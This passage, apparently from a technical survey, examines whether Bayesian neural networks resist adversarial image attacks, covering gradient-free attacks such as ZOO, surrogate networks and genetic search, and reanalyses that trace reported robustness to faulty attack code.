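If more accurate BNNs come closer to meeting the theorem's conditions, they should also be more robust. In earlier work on ordinary networks, the more accurate ones tended to be less robust. Carbone and colleagues trained more than 1,000 BNNs with HMC and VI on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, varying the width, depth, activation function and training settings, and compared them with ordinary networks. They attacked each network with FGSM and measured the largest change in any class's predicted probability, averaged over the test images.

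Among the HMC networks, the more accurate ones were also more robust, and so were the wider ones. For the VI networks, Bortolussi and colleagues describe the correlation between accuracy and robustness as negative, though weaker than for ordinary networks, and the benefit of width as less clear. They suggest that VI often underestimates uncertainty, so its samples are too similar and the BNN behaves almost like one ordinary network.

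That explanation fits the theory, since nearly identical networks have nearly identical gradients. But FGSM here followed the expected gradient of the average loss, so a network could also score well because its gradients were uninformative. More accurate networks may be more confident, and very confident networks have tiny gradients whether or not gradients cancel. The researchers also used a different $\varepsilon$ for each training method, so the plots can show trends within a method but not which method is more robust. Feng and colleagues later traced the high robust accuracies in both papers to faulty attacks. They don't dispute the theory in the infinite limit, but they say it doesn't seem to support the reported results.

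### Adversarial examples where the gradient is zero

Both papers acknowledge that a small gradient does not stop FGSM, which uses only the gradient's sign. Cancellation makes the sign harder to estimate, so the attacker needs more samples, but the sign is lost only when the gradient is exactly zero.

Even then, the theorem covers only gradients at points on the manifold. After one step off it, the next gradient can be nonzero, and PGD computes most of its gradients off the manifold. In the artificial problem of Bortolussi and colleagues, the limiting Gaussian process had no slope across the line at points on the line but did have one elsewhere.

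The following example has two equally likely networks, A and B, and two classes. An attacker can move a picture off the manifold along one direction by a signed distance $t$ between $-1$ and $1$. The true class's logit minus the other class's logit is $3+2t-5t^2$ in network A and $3-2t-5t^2$ in network B.

| $t$ | Probability, A | Probability, B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
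| 0.1 | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 0.94 | 0.68 | 0.81 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.26 |

At $t=0$, the slopes of the two logits are +2 and −2. Both networks give the true class the same probability, so the gradients of their losses, −0.095 and +0.095, cancel and the expected gradient is exactly zero. The loss of the averaged prediction also has zero gradient. But the average probability of the true class falls below one half at about $t=0.78$ and is 0.26 at $t=1$, so the BNN has an adversarial example well within the attacker's reach. By symmetry, there is another at $t=-1$.

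The numbers are invented, but the proof allows an average logit of the form $3-5t^2$. Moving a distance $t$ off a linear subspace leaves every $x\cdot x_n$ unchanged and increases $x\cdot x$ by $t^2$. For a wide, fully connected BNN, the average output is therefore a function of $t^2$. Its slope is always zero at $t=0$, but it can rise or fall as $t$ grows. The theorem doesn't limit how far it falls within $\varepsilon$, which depends on the kernel and the data.

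The exact gradient at $t=0$ gives an attacker no direction, so FGSM returns the picture unchanged. PGD from a random start at $t=0.1$ reaches the adversarial example by increasing $t$, because the average probability at that start falls by about 0.065 per unit of $t$.

Sampling noise can also help the attacker. If the attacker draws ten networks at random, the sample contains five of each kind only about a quarter of the time. The rest of the time, the estimated gradient isn't zero, and FGSM moves to $t=1$ or $t=-1$, both of which fool the BNN. With hundreds of pixels, a random combination of signs is much less likely to work.

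Bortolussi and colleagues point out that the theorem doesn't guarantee robustness to attacks that don't use gradients, although they also report that their BNNs resisted one such attack. In the two-network example, an attacker would find the adversarial example by comparing the BNN's outputs at $t=0$ and $t=1$.

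## How can a Bayesian network be attacked without its gradients?

An attacker who gets nothing useful from a BNN's gradients can still alter the image and see how the average prediction changes. Yuan and colleagues adapted three such attacks from work on ordinary networks because they thought the gradient would be uninformative if the expected gradient nearly vanishes. The zeroth-order attack (ZOO) estimates the gradient from differences between outputs. The surrogate-network attack trains an ordinary network to imitate the BNN and attacks the imitation. The genetic attack selects and recombines candidate perturbations without using any gradients.

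### Estimating the gradient from outputs

Let $\bar L(x)=-\ln\bar p_y(x)$ be the loss of the average prediction, where $\bar p_y$ is the average probability of the true class. To find out how the loss depends on pixel $i$, the attacker makes that pixel slightly brighter, then slightly darker, and compares the two losses:

$$\hat g_i=\frac{\bar L(x+h\,e_i)-\bar L(x-h\,e_i)}{2h}$$

Here $h$ is a small number and $e_i$ is 1 at pixel $i$ and 0 everywhere else. Each pixel takes two queries, so estimating the whole gradient once takes 1,568 queries for a 784-pixel MNIST image and 6,144 for a CIFAR-10 image. Comparing each brightened image with the original would take only 785 queries on MNIST, but the estimate is usually less accurate. The attacker then uses $\hat g$ in FGSM or PGD in place of the real gradient. Five steps of PGD on MNIST take 7,840 queries, and if the BNN averages 100 sampled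 networks for each answer, attacking one image takes 784,000 forward passes.

It isn't entirely clear which loss Yuan and colleagues used. They describe the result as the gradient of the expected loss, but also say it comes from queries to the predictive distribution. An attacker who sees only the average prediction can compute the loss of that prediction, but not the expected loss, which averages the losses of the individual predictions.

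Random weights make the estimate very noisy if the BNN draws new networks for every query. Suppose that the true class's probability has a standard deviation of 0.3 between sampled networks and that the BNN averages 100 of them. Each average then has an error of about 0.03, and the difference between two averages has an error of about 0.04. Suppose also that changing every one of the 784 pixels by 0.1 in the most damaging direction lowers the probability by 0.5, with each pixel contributing equally. With $h=0.01$, the two averages for one pixel should then differ by about 0.0001, which is hundreds of times smaller than the noise. Most of this noise disappears if both queries use the same sampled networks, as they do when the defender has saved a fixed set of HMC samples.

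### Training a substitute on the BNN's outputs

In the surrogate-network attack, the attacker runs the training images through the BNN and trains an ordinary network to imitate the class probabilities it returns. The attacker then runs FGSM or PGD on the ordinary network. Unlike the MEAN attack, this method doesn't require access to the BNN's weights. With the MNIST training set, it takes 60,000 queries, which is only six per image if the attacker goes on to attack all 10,000 test images, since the attack itself needs no further queries.

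Yuan and colleagues call their method BPDA, for "backwards pass differentiable approximation". Athalye, Carlini and Wagner had used the name for a narrower method, which attacks defences with a component that has no useful gradient, such as JPEG compression. Their attack runs the picture forward through the real classifier and uses a smooth approximation of that component only on the backward pass. The same idea applied to a BNN would query the BNN at every step and take only the gradient from the surrogate. Yuan and colleagues' version, as described, never checks its progress against the BNN. It is closer to the 2017 substitute-network attack by Papernot and colleagues, which Yuan and colleagues also cite.

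Training makes the surrogate match the BNN's predictions on the training images but does not constrain it elsewhere. Its gradients off the data manifold depend partly on its random initial weights. When its adversarial examples fool the BNN, the most likely reason is that both models rely on some of the same image features.

### The genetic attack

The genetic attack is based on *GenAttack*, which Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues designed for ordinary networks. On CIFAR-10, *GenAttack* needed about 2,568 times fewer queries than the leading black-box attack of the time. It also succeeded against a defence that randomly transforms its inputs, which made it a natural candidate for attacking BNNs.

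Yuan and colleagues give the following algorithm for a picture $x$ with correct class $c$:

1. Draw $N$ random candidates. Each is the same size as the picture, and each of its entries is either $+\varepsilon$ or $-\varepsilon$.
2. Add each candidate $m$ to the picture, clip the pixels to the range from 0 to 1, and query the BNN. The candidate's fitness is $F(m)=-\ln\bar p_c\big(\mathrm{clip}(x+m)\big)$, so it is high when the BNN gives the correct class a low average probability.
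3. Draw two candidates at random, with replacement, and keep the fitter one as a parent. Repeat this tournament until there are $N$ parents.
4. Take the parents in pairs. For each pair, choose a random position for a horizontal or vertical cut, and swap the parts on one side of it to make two children.
5. With probability $R$, mutate a child by flipping the sign of one randomly chosen pixel.
6. Score the children and repeat from the tournaments onwards. After $G$ generations, return the picture altered by the fittest member of the final population.

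The main text describes the starting candidates as uniform draws from within $\varepsilon$ of the picture, but the appendix and pseudocode use only $+\varepsilon$ and $-\varepsilon$.

We can trace one generation on a picture of two by two grey pixels, using the two-network BNN from the previous section. Its average probability for the true class was 0.95 at the original picture ($t=0$), 0.81 at $t=0.5$ and 0.26 at $t=1$, and negative values of $t$ gave the same probabilities. Suppose that the vulnerable direction is a checkerboard, in which the top-left and bottom-right pixels become brighter and the other two darker. Then $t$ is the number of pixels that match the checkerboard, minus the number that don't, divided by four. The population has four candidates:

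| Candidate | Top row | Bottom row | $t$ | Average probability | Fitness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | + + | − + | 0.5 | 0.81 | 0.21 |
| 2 | + − | + + | 0.5 | 0.81 | 0.21 |
| 3 | + + | + + | 0 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| 4 | + + | − − | 0 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

None of these candidates fools the BNN. Suppose the first tournament draws candidates 2 and 4, and candidate 2 wins. The second draws 1 and 3, the third draws 3 and 1, and candidate 1 wins both. The fourth draws 4 and 3, which are tied. The pseudocode keeps the second one drawn in a tie, so candidate 3 wins. The parents are therefore 2, 1, 1 and 3.

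For parents 2 and 1, the algorithm happens to choose a horizontal cut through the middle. The first child gets the top row of candidate 2 and the bottom row of candidate 1, which together make the complete checkerboard. It has $t=1$, an average probability of 0.26 and a fitness of 1.35, so it is an adversarial example. The other child is positive everywhere and has $t=0$. For parents 1 and 3, a vertical cut through the middle produces two children identical to their parents. Suppose mutation then flips the top-right pixel of the copy of candidate 3, which raises that child's fitness from 0.05 to 0.21, and leaves the other three children unchanged.

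Crossover produced most of the improvement here because each parent already had half the pattern. Mutation alone would be slow on a real image, since it changes at most one of 784 pixels per child.

The algorithm can also lose a good candidate, because even the fittest one isn't guaranteed to enter the next generation. In a population of four, the fittest candidate has a 10% chance of missing every tournament, and this chance approaches 13.5% as the population grows. Even if it becomes a parent, crossover may break up its pattern. An attacker can avoid the problem by stopping as soon as any candidate fools the BNN.

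A candidate with higher fitness can also fail where one with lower fitness succeeds. If the true class has a probability of 0.40 and the other classes have 0.35 and 0.25, the BNN is still right. If the true class has 0.45 and another class has 0.55, the BNN is wrong, but this candidate has the lower fitness. Recent score-based attacks usually minimise the margin instead, which is the true class's score minus the highest other score. *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) defines success as reaching a negative margin.

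### The experiments

Yuan and colleagues compared five ways of approximating the posterior:

- HMC.
- Bayes by Backprop, a standard form of mean-field VI.
- VOGN (variational online Gauss–Newton), which fits a Gaussian posterior with an optimiser similar to Adam.
- NoisyAdam, which adapts Adam itself for the same purpose.
- SWAG.

The MNIST networks had one hidden layer of 128 to 2,048 units, and all classified at least 95% of clean images correctly. The Fashion-MNIST networks had two hidden layers of 512, 1,024 or 2,048 units each and were 80% to 90% accurate. Yuan and colleagues measured accuracy on 500 test images, with $\varepsilon=0.1$ for MNIST and 0.05 for Fashion-MNIST. Their PGD attack used five steps and one restart.

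| Posterior | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| HMC | Genetic attack best, up to 40% better than PGD; surrogate second; ZOO about equal to PGD | Genetic attack best, up to 30% better than PGD |
| The other four | Genetic attack best | PGD best, genetic attack slightly worse |

On MNIST, the HMC networks still classified about 95% of the images correctly after PGD, while the SWAG networks fell to about 10%, no better than guessing. The genetic attack also beat FGSM on MNIST for every kind of posterior.

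Yuan and colleagues conclude that PGD becomes more effective as the posterior approximation becomes cruder. The SWAG results fit this conclusion well. The Fashion-MNIST results fit less well, because PGD was still the best attack on the Bayes by Backprop networks even though they also resisted attacks quite well. They suggest that variational methods approximate the posterior poorly on harder data, which leaves a gradient that PGD can use.

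The most important result is that the genetic attack found many adversarial examples for the HMC networks on MNIST, even with a third of the usual $\varepsilon$. PGD had found hardly any, so testing with PGD had greatly overestimated these networks' robustness, whatever the reason for PGD's failure.

### What "up to 40%" measures

Yuan and colleagues describe the 40% in two ways. In the introduction, they say the attacks found adversarial examples for "up to 40% of images which remained correctly classified" after a gradient-based attack. In the results, they say the genetic attack was up to 40% more effective than PGD on the HMC networks.

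For MNIST, the two readings of the 40% figure give nearly the same robust accuracy. If 95% of 500 images survive PGD, 475 remain. If the genetic attack fools the BNN on 40% of those, it succeeds on 190 images and robust accuracy falls to 57%. If the 40% means percentage points, it succeeds on 200 and robust accuracy falls to 55%. The figure can't sensibly mean 40% more successes than PGD, because PGD had so few. If PGD had fooled the BNN on ten images, the genetic attack would have fooled it on only fourteen.

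The readings differ more on Fashion-MNIST, where clean accuracy was lower and PGD may have left fewer images for the genetic attack. For example, if robust accuracy after PGD was 70%, a genetic attack that succeeded on 30% of the images still classified correctly would reduce it to 49%, whereas a drop of 30 percentage points would reduce it to 40%.

"Up to" also means these are the largest differences among networks of various widths, so the typical difference was presumably smaller. The largest differences are unlikely to be due to chance, since an accuracy measured on 500 images has a sampling error of only about two percentage points.

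### Whether the comparison was fair

The number of queries matters a lot in this comparison, but Yuan and colleagues don't give the population size, number of generations or mutation rate in the paper, and refer readers to their released code instead. MindSpore (2019), a machine-learning library from Huawei, includes a version of *GenAttack* with a default population of six. Its mutation step changes each pixel with probability 0.005, or about four pixels per MNIST candidate, while the algorithm of Yuan and colleagues changes at most one.

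They do estimate PGD's computation, at 1,000 gradients on an ordinary network. Assuming 100 sampled networks per step, that corresponds to five steps in each of two runs. Computing a gradient takes roughly as long as two or three forward passes, so the genetic attack could make only about 20 to 30 queries in the same time if each query also averages 100 networks. A population of six would use them up in about four generations, which is hardly enough to search $2^{784}$ sign patterns. Unless it averaged far fewer networks per query, the genetic attack almost certainly used much more computation than PGD. A PGD attack with the same computation might have done better.

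The two attacks also had different objectives. PGD followed the expected gradient, which is the gradient of the average loss, while the genetic attack used the loss of the average prediction as its fitness. The PGD baseline may have had other faults too, since Feng and colleagues found errors in the code of related papers by two of the same researchers.

The adversarial examples are real whether or not the comparison was fair, and a defender can't dismiss a successful attack because it took longer. Fairness does matter for the claim that BNNs call for gradient-free attacks. Yuan and colleagues showed that one gradient-free attack could beat one short gradient-based attack, which is much weaker evidence for that claim than a fair comparison would be.

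The surrogate-network attack also used gradients, but it took them from an ordinary network, and it beat PGD on the HMC networks. Yuan and colleagues plausibly attribute its success to building the perturbation without using the BNN, so that the BNN's uninformative gradients can't affect it. The result also shows that gradients were good enough to find some of these adversarial examples, and that something was wrong with the particular gradients PGD was using.

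### Why a jump can work where a slope doesn't

If the true gradient is zero, a more accurate finite difference only gets closer to zero. In the two-network example, the loss is the same at $t$ and $-t$, so the two terms in the central-difference formula cancel and the estimate is zero for every $h$. At $h=1$, both queries return wrong answers, but an attacker who looks only at the difference would miss these two adversarial examples.

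A one-sided difference does better here. The average probability falls very slightly between $t=0$ and $t=0.1$, so the loss rises and the attacker steps to the right. The estimate is nonzero because it includes some of the curvature as well as the slope. But this method isn't reliable for a whole image. If the gradient is zero and the loss curves upwards equally in both directions for every pixel, the one-sided estimate is positive for every pixel, so FGSM brightens the whole image and the attacker learns nothing about which combinations of pixels work well together.

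The genetic attack evaluates the BNN at the full distance allowed, so a flat loss near the original image doesn't matter. The attack also depends only on which of two candidates has the higher fitness, so tiny differences are enough unless rounding or sampling noise hides them.

Rounding, as well as vanishing expected gradients, can cause a flat start. If the BNN's probability for the true class rounds to exactly 1 at the original picture and at both nearby queries, the finite difference is zero. The genetic attack's jump of $\varepsilon$ in every pixel may lower the probability enough to distinguish its candidates. If the probability still rounds to 1 for all of them, every tournament is a tie and the genetic attack fails too. PGD and ZOO both failed on the HMC networks, but the experiments can't show whether the gradients cancelled or the probability saturated, because either would make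 both attacks fail.

ZOO did only about as well as PGD, which makes it less likely that PGD failed just because it targeted the average loss. If that were the only reason, ZOO should have done clearly better, assuming it used the average prediction. However, noisy gradient estimates could also explain ZOO's result if the BNN drew new networks for each query.

The size of the jump can't be the whole explanation either, because its direction evidently matters in practice. In the idealised case of a wide, fully connected BNN and data in a linear subspace, the average output depends only on how far the picture has moved off the subspace. Most directions in pixel space lead off the manifold, so a random pattern of $+\varepsilon$ and $-\varepsilon$ would move the picture almost as far as possible and should fool the BNN about as well as a long search. Feng and colleagues tested something similar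 by adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 per pixel, three times the $\varepsilon$ of Yuan and colleagues, to half of a set of MNIST images. The noise did almost no damage to their HMC-trained convolutional network, which scored 99.95% on accuracy averaged over different rates of rejecting uncertain images, compared with 99.98% when all the images were clean.

The genetic attack needs many generations to find a good direction because random perturbations have little effect. Suppose the average logit falls linearly and every pixel matters equally. A random sign pattern then typically has only 1/28 of the largest possible effect, because the contributions of the 784 pixels mostly cancel and the square root of 784 is 28. The best of 100 random patterns would typically achieve about 9% of the largest possible effect. The attack has to build up the rest by recombining parts of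 good candidates.

Restricting each pixel's change to $+\varepsilon$ or $-\varepsilon$ can make the attack miss adversarial examples that lie inside the allowed region, even when there are none at its corners. Yuan and colleagues try only the corners because the largest perturbations seem most likely to work. On MNIST, clipping lets the attack reach some other points, because darkening a black background pixel has no effect. For those pixels, the attacker chooses between a change of $\varepsilon$ and no change.

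### ZOO on Bayesian and ordinary networks

Bortolussi and colleagues found that ZOO, a gradient-free attack, was much less effective on BNNs than on ordinary networks, which at first seems to contradict the genetic attack's success. They chose ZOO because it had worked against networks designed to hide their gradients, and they ran it on the most accurate of their HMC and VI networks for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. It was less effective on the HMC networks than on the VI networks. They conclude that BNNs can resist both gradient-based and gradient-free attacks.

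Their evidence supports a narrower conclusion. ZOO avoids backpropagation, but it still follows an estimate of the gradient, so it's the gradient-free attack most likely to fail when PGD does. Yuan and colleagues had also found that ZOO was no better than PGD on their HMC networks. The two papers largely agree about ZOO but differ in how far they generalise from it, and the genetic attack is a good reason not to generalise to attacks that search by other means. Bortolussi and colleagues themselves say, when discussing limitations, that their experiments suggest extra robustness only to specific gradient-free attacks.

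The comparison with ordinary networks also has the same weaknesses as the FGSM experiments, because it measures changes in probability instead of successful attacks and uses a different $\varepsilon$ for each training method.

There is still some evidence that Bayesian networks are more robust than ordinary ones. Yuan and colleagues point out that their HMC networks remained much more robust, even after the genetic attack, than other papers report for ordinary networks. Bortolussi and colleagues measured a robust accuracy of 33% for an ordinary MNIST network after 15 steps of PGD at $\varepsilon=0.1$, the value that Yuan and colleagues used. The worst-hit HMC network of Yuan and colleagues had a robust accuracy of at least 55% after the genetic attack, by either reading of "up to 40%". But PGD usually works well on ordinary networks, and a genetic search with an unstated number of queries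 may have missed many adversarial examples. A fair test would run the same genetic attack on both kinds of network.

### Later query-based attacks

Query-based attacks have improved considerably since 2020, but nobody appears to have tested the newest ones on BNNs. Recent evaluations of BNNs, such as the one in *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness*, rely on gradients. Feng and colleagues used only gradient-based attacks because these broke every BNN they tried. For models that PGD can't break, they recommend AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks that includes a query-based search.

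Random search would be the simplest alternative to the genetic attack. As *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) describes it, the attacker proposes a random change and keeps it if the true class's score falls. It needs no population or crossover. With a BNN, the noise from new samples again makes it hard to tell whether a change helped. In the earlier example, the difference between two answers has an error of about 0.04. Flipping one pixel from $+\varepsilon$ to $-\varepsilon$ might lower the true class's probability by 0.001, and the attacker would see a fall only 51% of the time. If a change lowered the probability by 0.05, the attacker would see a fall 88% of the time. Against a BNN that keeps drawing new networks, the attacker should therefore change large blocks of pixels, at least at first. The genetic attack does this through crossover, but the effects of its one-pixel mutations would be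 nearly undetectable.

*Random Logit Scaling* proposes adding such noise deliberately by multiplying an ordinary network's logits by a random factor. This doesn't change which class has the highest score, but it makes it harder for an attacker to compare successive scores. The noise in a BNN's answers has a similar effect, but averaging more networks to improve predictions also reduces the noise.

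*GRAPE* (2026) tries to reduce the number of queries with Bayesian optimisation, in which the attacker fits a statistical model to the answers so far and uses it to choose the next query. Here the attacker's search is Bayesian, but the network under attack is an ordinary one. *GRAPE* includes attacks on 784-pixel MNIST images, so the method can at least work on images of the size Yuan and colleagues used. It could be especially useful against a BNN that averages 100 networks for every answer, because each query takes a lot of computation.

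Papers in this field now usually state a query limit. *Dashed Line Defense*, for example, counts an attack as a failure if it finds no adversarial example within a fixed number of queries. Such limits would have made the comparison between PGD, ZOO and the genetic attack much easier to interpret.

Some systems return only the predicted class. ZOO and the genetic attack, as Yuan and colleagues describe them, can't attack such systems because both need probabilities. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) presents an attack that uses only labels and succeeds more often than earlier ones against adversarially trained networks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. A BNN would reliably return the same label when its average prediction strongly favours one class. Near the boundary between two classes, the label could change from one query to the next as the BNN draws new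 networks. Label-only attacks often search along that boundary, so they might have to repeat each query and take a majority vote.

The same paper tests its attack against Blacklight, a defence that looks for suspiciously similar queries. Blacklight is meant to detect attacks like genetic ones, which send the classifier many altered copies of one picture. The label-only attack avoids detection by making its queries more random. The randomness in a BNN's weights does not alert a defender to an attack as Blacklight can.

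An attacker can avoid queries altogether by training a separate BNN on similar data. Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025), in *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models*, tested this on a BNN that predicts wine quality from 11 chemical measurements. In their scenario, a dishonest winery wants to raise the expected value of a bottle from about 1.4 to 3 by slightly altering the measurements. It computes the alteration by gradient descent on its own BNN, which has a different design from the target but the same training data. When the Euclidean length of the change was limited to 0.5, this attack worked almost as well as one with full knowledge of the target.

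When the winery had only a third of the training data, the typical distance from the target value was 0.73. When it had the whole dataset but only the seven most useful measurements, the distance fell to 0.43. With only the seven least useful measurements, it rose to 1.36. The target network had a single hidden layer of three units, so these results provide little evidence about image classifiers. They suggest, however, that hiding a BNN's weights and design offers little protection if an attacker can get its training data.

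## Were Bayesian networks robust, or were the attacks on them faulty?

Much of the evidence that BNNs resist gradient-based attacks comes from one small table in *Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Gradient-Based Attacks*. Carbone and colleagues attacked 500 test images at $\varepsilon=0.1$ with FGSM and 15 steps of PGD, using gradients averaged over 250 sampled networks. For comparison, they also altered images by randomly adding either $+\varepsilon$ or $-\varepsilon$ to every pixel. The table's figures are robust accuracies.

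| Dataset and posterior | Random noise | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, HMC | 85.0% | 96.0% | 97.0% |
| MNIST, VI | 95.6% | 93.6% | 93.8% |
| Fashion-MNIST, HMC | 81.2% | 84.8% | 82.6% |
| Fashion-MNIST, VI | 74.4% | 83.4% | 91.6% |

In three of the four rows, random noise did more damage than either attack. Carbone and colleagues took this as a sign that the expected gradient had vanished, as their theory predicted, but such a result is also a standard warning sign of gradient masking. With HMC on MNIST, the BNN misclassified 75 of the 500 images after random noise, but only 20 after FGSM and 15 after PGD. HMC networks of this kind misclassify about 5% of clean MNIST images, so the two attacks had practically no effect.

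FGSM with a useful gradient should work much better than random noise, because the effects of most changes in a random pattern cancel out. Even with a useless gradient, it should work about as well as random noise, because if sampling noise decides every sign, FGSM still moves every pixel by $\varepsilon$ in a more or less random direction. To do clearly worse, FGSM has to pick unusually harmless directions or leave pixels unchanged, and it leaves them unchanged only where the gradient is exactly zero. Rounding produces exact zeros, but imperfect cancellation between sampled networks normally wouldn't.

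In the last row, 15 steps of PGD lowered accuracy less than the single step of FGSM, which is another of the warning signs that Athalye, Carlini and Wagner listed. The 91.6% accuracy after PGD is about the same as Carbone and colleagues reported for a VI network on clean Fashion-MNIST images.

The claim was of robustness only to gradient-based attacks, so the random-noise results didn't contradict it. But the claim requires the posterior to be the reason the gradients are uninformative. If a bug or numerical error had made them uninformative instead, a correct gradient-based attack would succeed.

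### Three faults in the released code

Feng and colleagues examined the code behind these results and found three faults:

- The attacks followed the expected gradient instead of the gradient of the loss of the average prediction. The formula for FGSM in the 2020 paper does this too, so it was a choice of method and not a programming slip.
- The code applied the softmax function twice.
- The sampled networks produced such large logits that the gradient was exactly zero in a large fraction of cases.

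It is easy to apply softmax twice by mistake. Attack software written for ordinary networks takes logits as input, and its loss function uses softmax to turn them into probabilities. A BNN has to average probabilities, so it applies softmax before the attack software receives its output. The software then treats those probabilities as logits and applies softmax again.

Suppose that a BNN is certain of one class out of ten. Its output is 1 for that class and 0 for the other nine. The second softmax turns the 1 into

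$$\frac{e^1}{e^1+9e^0}=\frac{2.718}{11.718}\approx0.23$$

and each of the zeros into 0.085. The most confident prediction possible now looks like a weak preference. The next table shows what happens to the cross-entropy loss if all the remaining probability is on one other class.

| Probability of the true class | Loss with one softmax | Loss with two |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.46 |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 1.55 |
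| 0.5 | 0.69 | 1.92 |
| 0.1 | 2.30 | 2.35 |
| 0 | no upper limit | 2.46 |

### Which faults matter when only the sign counts

FGSM and PGD use only signs, so a fault can weaken them only by changing signs or by making the gradient exactly zero.

The second softmax changes fewer signs than the table might suggest. Let $p$ be the true class's probability in one sampled network, let all the rest be on class $c$, and let $z$ be the true class's logit minus that of $c$. With one softmax, the slope of the loss with respect to $z$ is $-(1-p)$. With two, it is

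$$-p(1-p)\,(1-q_y+q_c)$$

where $q_y$ and $q_c$ are the outputs of the second softmax for the two classes. With ten classes, the last bracket always lies between 0.85 and 1.15. At $p=0.99$ the slope shrinks from 0.010 to 0.0085 and keeps its sign, so FGSM on that network alone would alter the image in exactly the same way. With more than two competing classes, some signs can change.

In a BNN, the second softmax also changes how much each sampled network contributes, but this may help the attacker. Apart from the bracket, which barely varies, each network now counts in proportion to $p(1-p)$, as it would under the loss of the average prediction. This happens because the doubled loss is nearly linear in the probability, as the table shows, and for a linear loss the two objectives agree. In the earlier two-network example, the expected gradient was −0.02 and pointed the wrong way. If the code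 applies a second softmax to each network's output, the gradient becomes +0.02 and points the right way.

Following the expected gradient is a more serious fault on its own, because that gradient can have the wrong sign wherever the sampled networks disagree. The zero gradients are the most serious of the three faults, and they would also explain why FGSM did worse than random noise.

This ranking follows from the arithmetic, but no experiment has confirmed it. Feng and colleagues corrected all the faults together and reported only the combined effect.

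### What the corrected attacks found

Feng and colleagues avoided zero gradients by dividing all the logits by 100 while computing the attack. If the true class's logit leads by 300, its probability rounds to exactly 1 and the gradient is zero. After the division, the lead is 3, the probability is about 0.95 with two classes, and the gradient is usable. The division doesn't change which class any single sampled network prefers, but it can change the average prediction because very confident networks lose some of their influence. The attack is therefore computed on a slightly different BNN. This doesn't invalidate the results, because they tested the altered images on the original BNN, without the division.

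They also removed the second softmax, attacked the loss of the average prediction, and gave PGD 40 steps.

| MNIST | Clean | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMC, as first reported | not given | 96.0% | 97.0% |
| HMC, corrected attack | 95.9% | 11.6% | 2.2% |
| VI, as first reported | not given | 93.6% | 93.8% |
| VI, corrected attack | 97.4% | 51.5% | 0.07% |

PGD now made the HMC network misclassify almost every image, and the VI network classified only about 7 images in 10,000 correctly under the same attack. Testing the VI network with FGSM alone would still have been misleading, because it classified half the images correctly under that attack.

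But the reported and corrected figures don't use the same $\varepsilon$. Carbone and colleagues used 0.1, while Feng and colleagues, according to their appendix, broke these networks at 0.3. Some of the fall from 97.0% to 2.2% must come from letting the attacker change each pixel three times as much. Random noise of 0.1 had already lowered the original HMC network's accuracy by about ten points, and Feng and colleagues don't report the effect of random noise of 0.3. The corrected figures therefore show that these BNNs aren't robust at 0.3, the standard perturbation size for MNIST, but not what the correct figures at 0.1 would have been.

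### Other studies with faulty attacks

Feng and colleagues tried to re-examine every paper that claimed BNNs were robust, had public code and hadn't already been refuted. One was a 2021 paper by Zhang and colleagues, who added a penalty to a BNN's training to make it more robust. Their evaluation code also applied the softmax function twice, and it computed each gradient from a single randomly chosen network.

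The PGD step size was an even odder mistake. Feng and colleagues give it as 10,000 in their text, but the code they print has 100,000. Both values are far too large when no pixel may change by more than 0.3. After each step, the code moves every pixel back to within $\varepsilon$ of its original value, so a huge step sends a pixel to $+\varepsilon$ or $-\varepsilon$ from that value unless its gradient is zero. The attack jumps from one corner of the permitted region to another 15 times and never makes a small adjustment. The final image depends only on the last gradient, which came from one sampled network.

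Feng and colleagues trained the BNN with the published code and attacked it with both the original and corrected procedures. The corrected attack used a step size of a tenth of $\varepsilon$ and averaged the predictions of several sampled networks.

| MNIST | FGSM | PGD, 15 steps |
|---|---|---|
| ε = 0.16, original attack | 44.2% | 11.4% |
| ε = 0.16, corrected attack | 24.0% | 4.2% |
| ε = 0.3, original attack | 25.3% | 3.6% |
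| ε = 0.3, corrected attack | 8.6% | 0.04% |

The corrected FGSM roughly halved the robust accuracy at $\varepsilon=0.16$, where Zhang and colleagues had claimed the largest benefit. Even the original PGD had left only 11.4%, so the network was not robust in absolute terms before the correction either. Feng and colleagues conclude that the penalty brings no significant gain, but their published figures include no BNN trained without it. The figures are therefore stronger evidence that the network was vulnerable than that the penalty was useless.

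The third set of code came from a 2018 study by Smith and Gal, who used Monte Carlo dropout to detect adversarial photographs of cats and dogs. It also had a second softmax, which turns a probability of 1 into 0.73 when there are two classes. The code left the network's normalisation layers in training mode, so they rescaled the signals inside the network using the statistics of the current batch. Clean, noisy and adversarial photographs went through in separate batches, so these statistics could reveal which kind of photograph a batch held. Finally, the code clipped the noisy photographs' pixel values to the range from 0 to 1, although they ran up to 255, which erased most of the picture. These faults made the method look better at detecting adversarial examples than it was.

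Other claims can't be checked in this way. Feng and colleagues point out that Pang and colleagues released no code. Uchendu and colleagues, who in 2021 reported a marginal advantage for two large image networks trained with VI, also released none. A slightly weaker attack on the BNN would produce an advantage of about that size.

Some of the earlier evidence was unfavourable to BNNs. In 2020, Däubener and colleagues noted that attackers had broken BNNs by averaging gradients over several posterior samples. Arno Blaas's doctoral thesis at Oxford (2021) compared an HMC-trained BNN with an ordinary network on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and found no difference in robustness, which Feng and colleagues call the first negative evidence of this kind. Blaas used the same datasets and sampling method as Carbone and colleagues, so the high robust accuracies they reported are harder to attribute to HMC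 itself.

### New trials with four kinds of posterior

Correcting other researchers' code shows that their evidence was bad, but their networks might also have been unusually weak. Feng and colleagues therefore trained their own BNNs using HMC, Monte Carlo dropout, mean-field VI and function-space variational inference (FSVI), a newer method that optimises the distribution over the functions a network computes. They regarded FSVI as the state of the art for uncertainty estimates.

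Each attack step used 10 posterior samples, PGD took 40 steps, and each prediction averaged 100 samples. The next table gives robust accuracy at the standard perturbation sizes of 0.3, 0.1 and 8/255. The networks for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST had four layers, and those for CIFAR-10 were ResNet-18s. HMC took too much computation for a ResNet-18.

| Training | MNIST, FGSM | MNIST, PGD | Fashion-MNIST, FGSM | Fashion-MNIST, PGD | CIFAR-10, FGSM | CIFAR-10, PGD |
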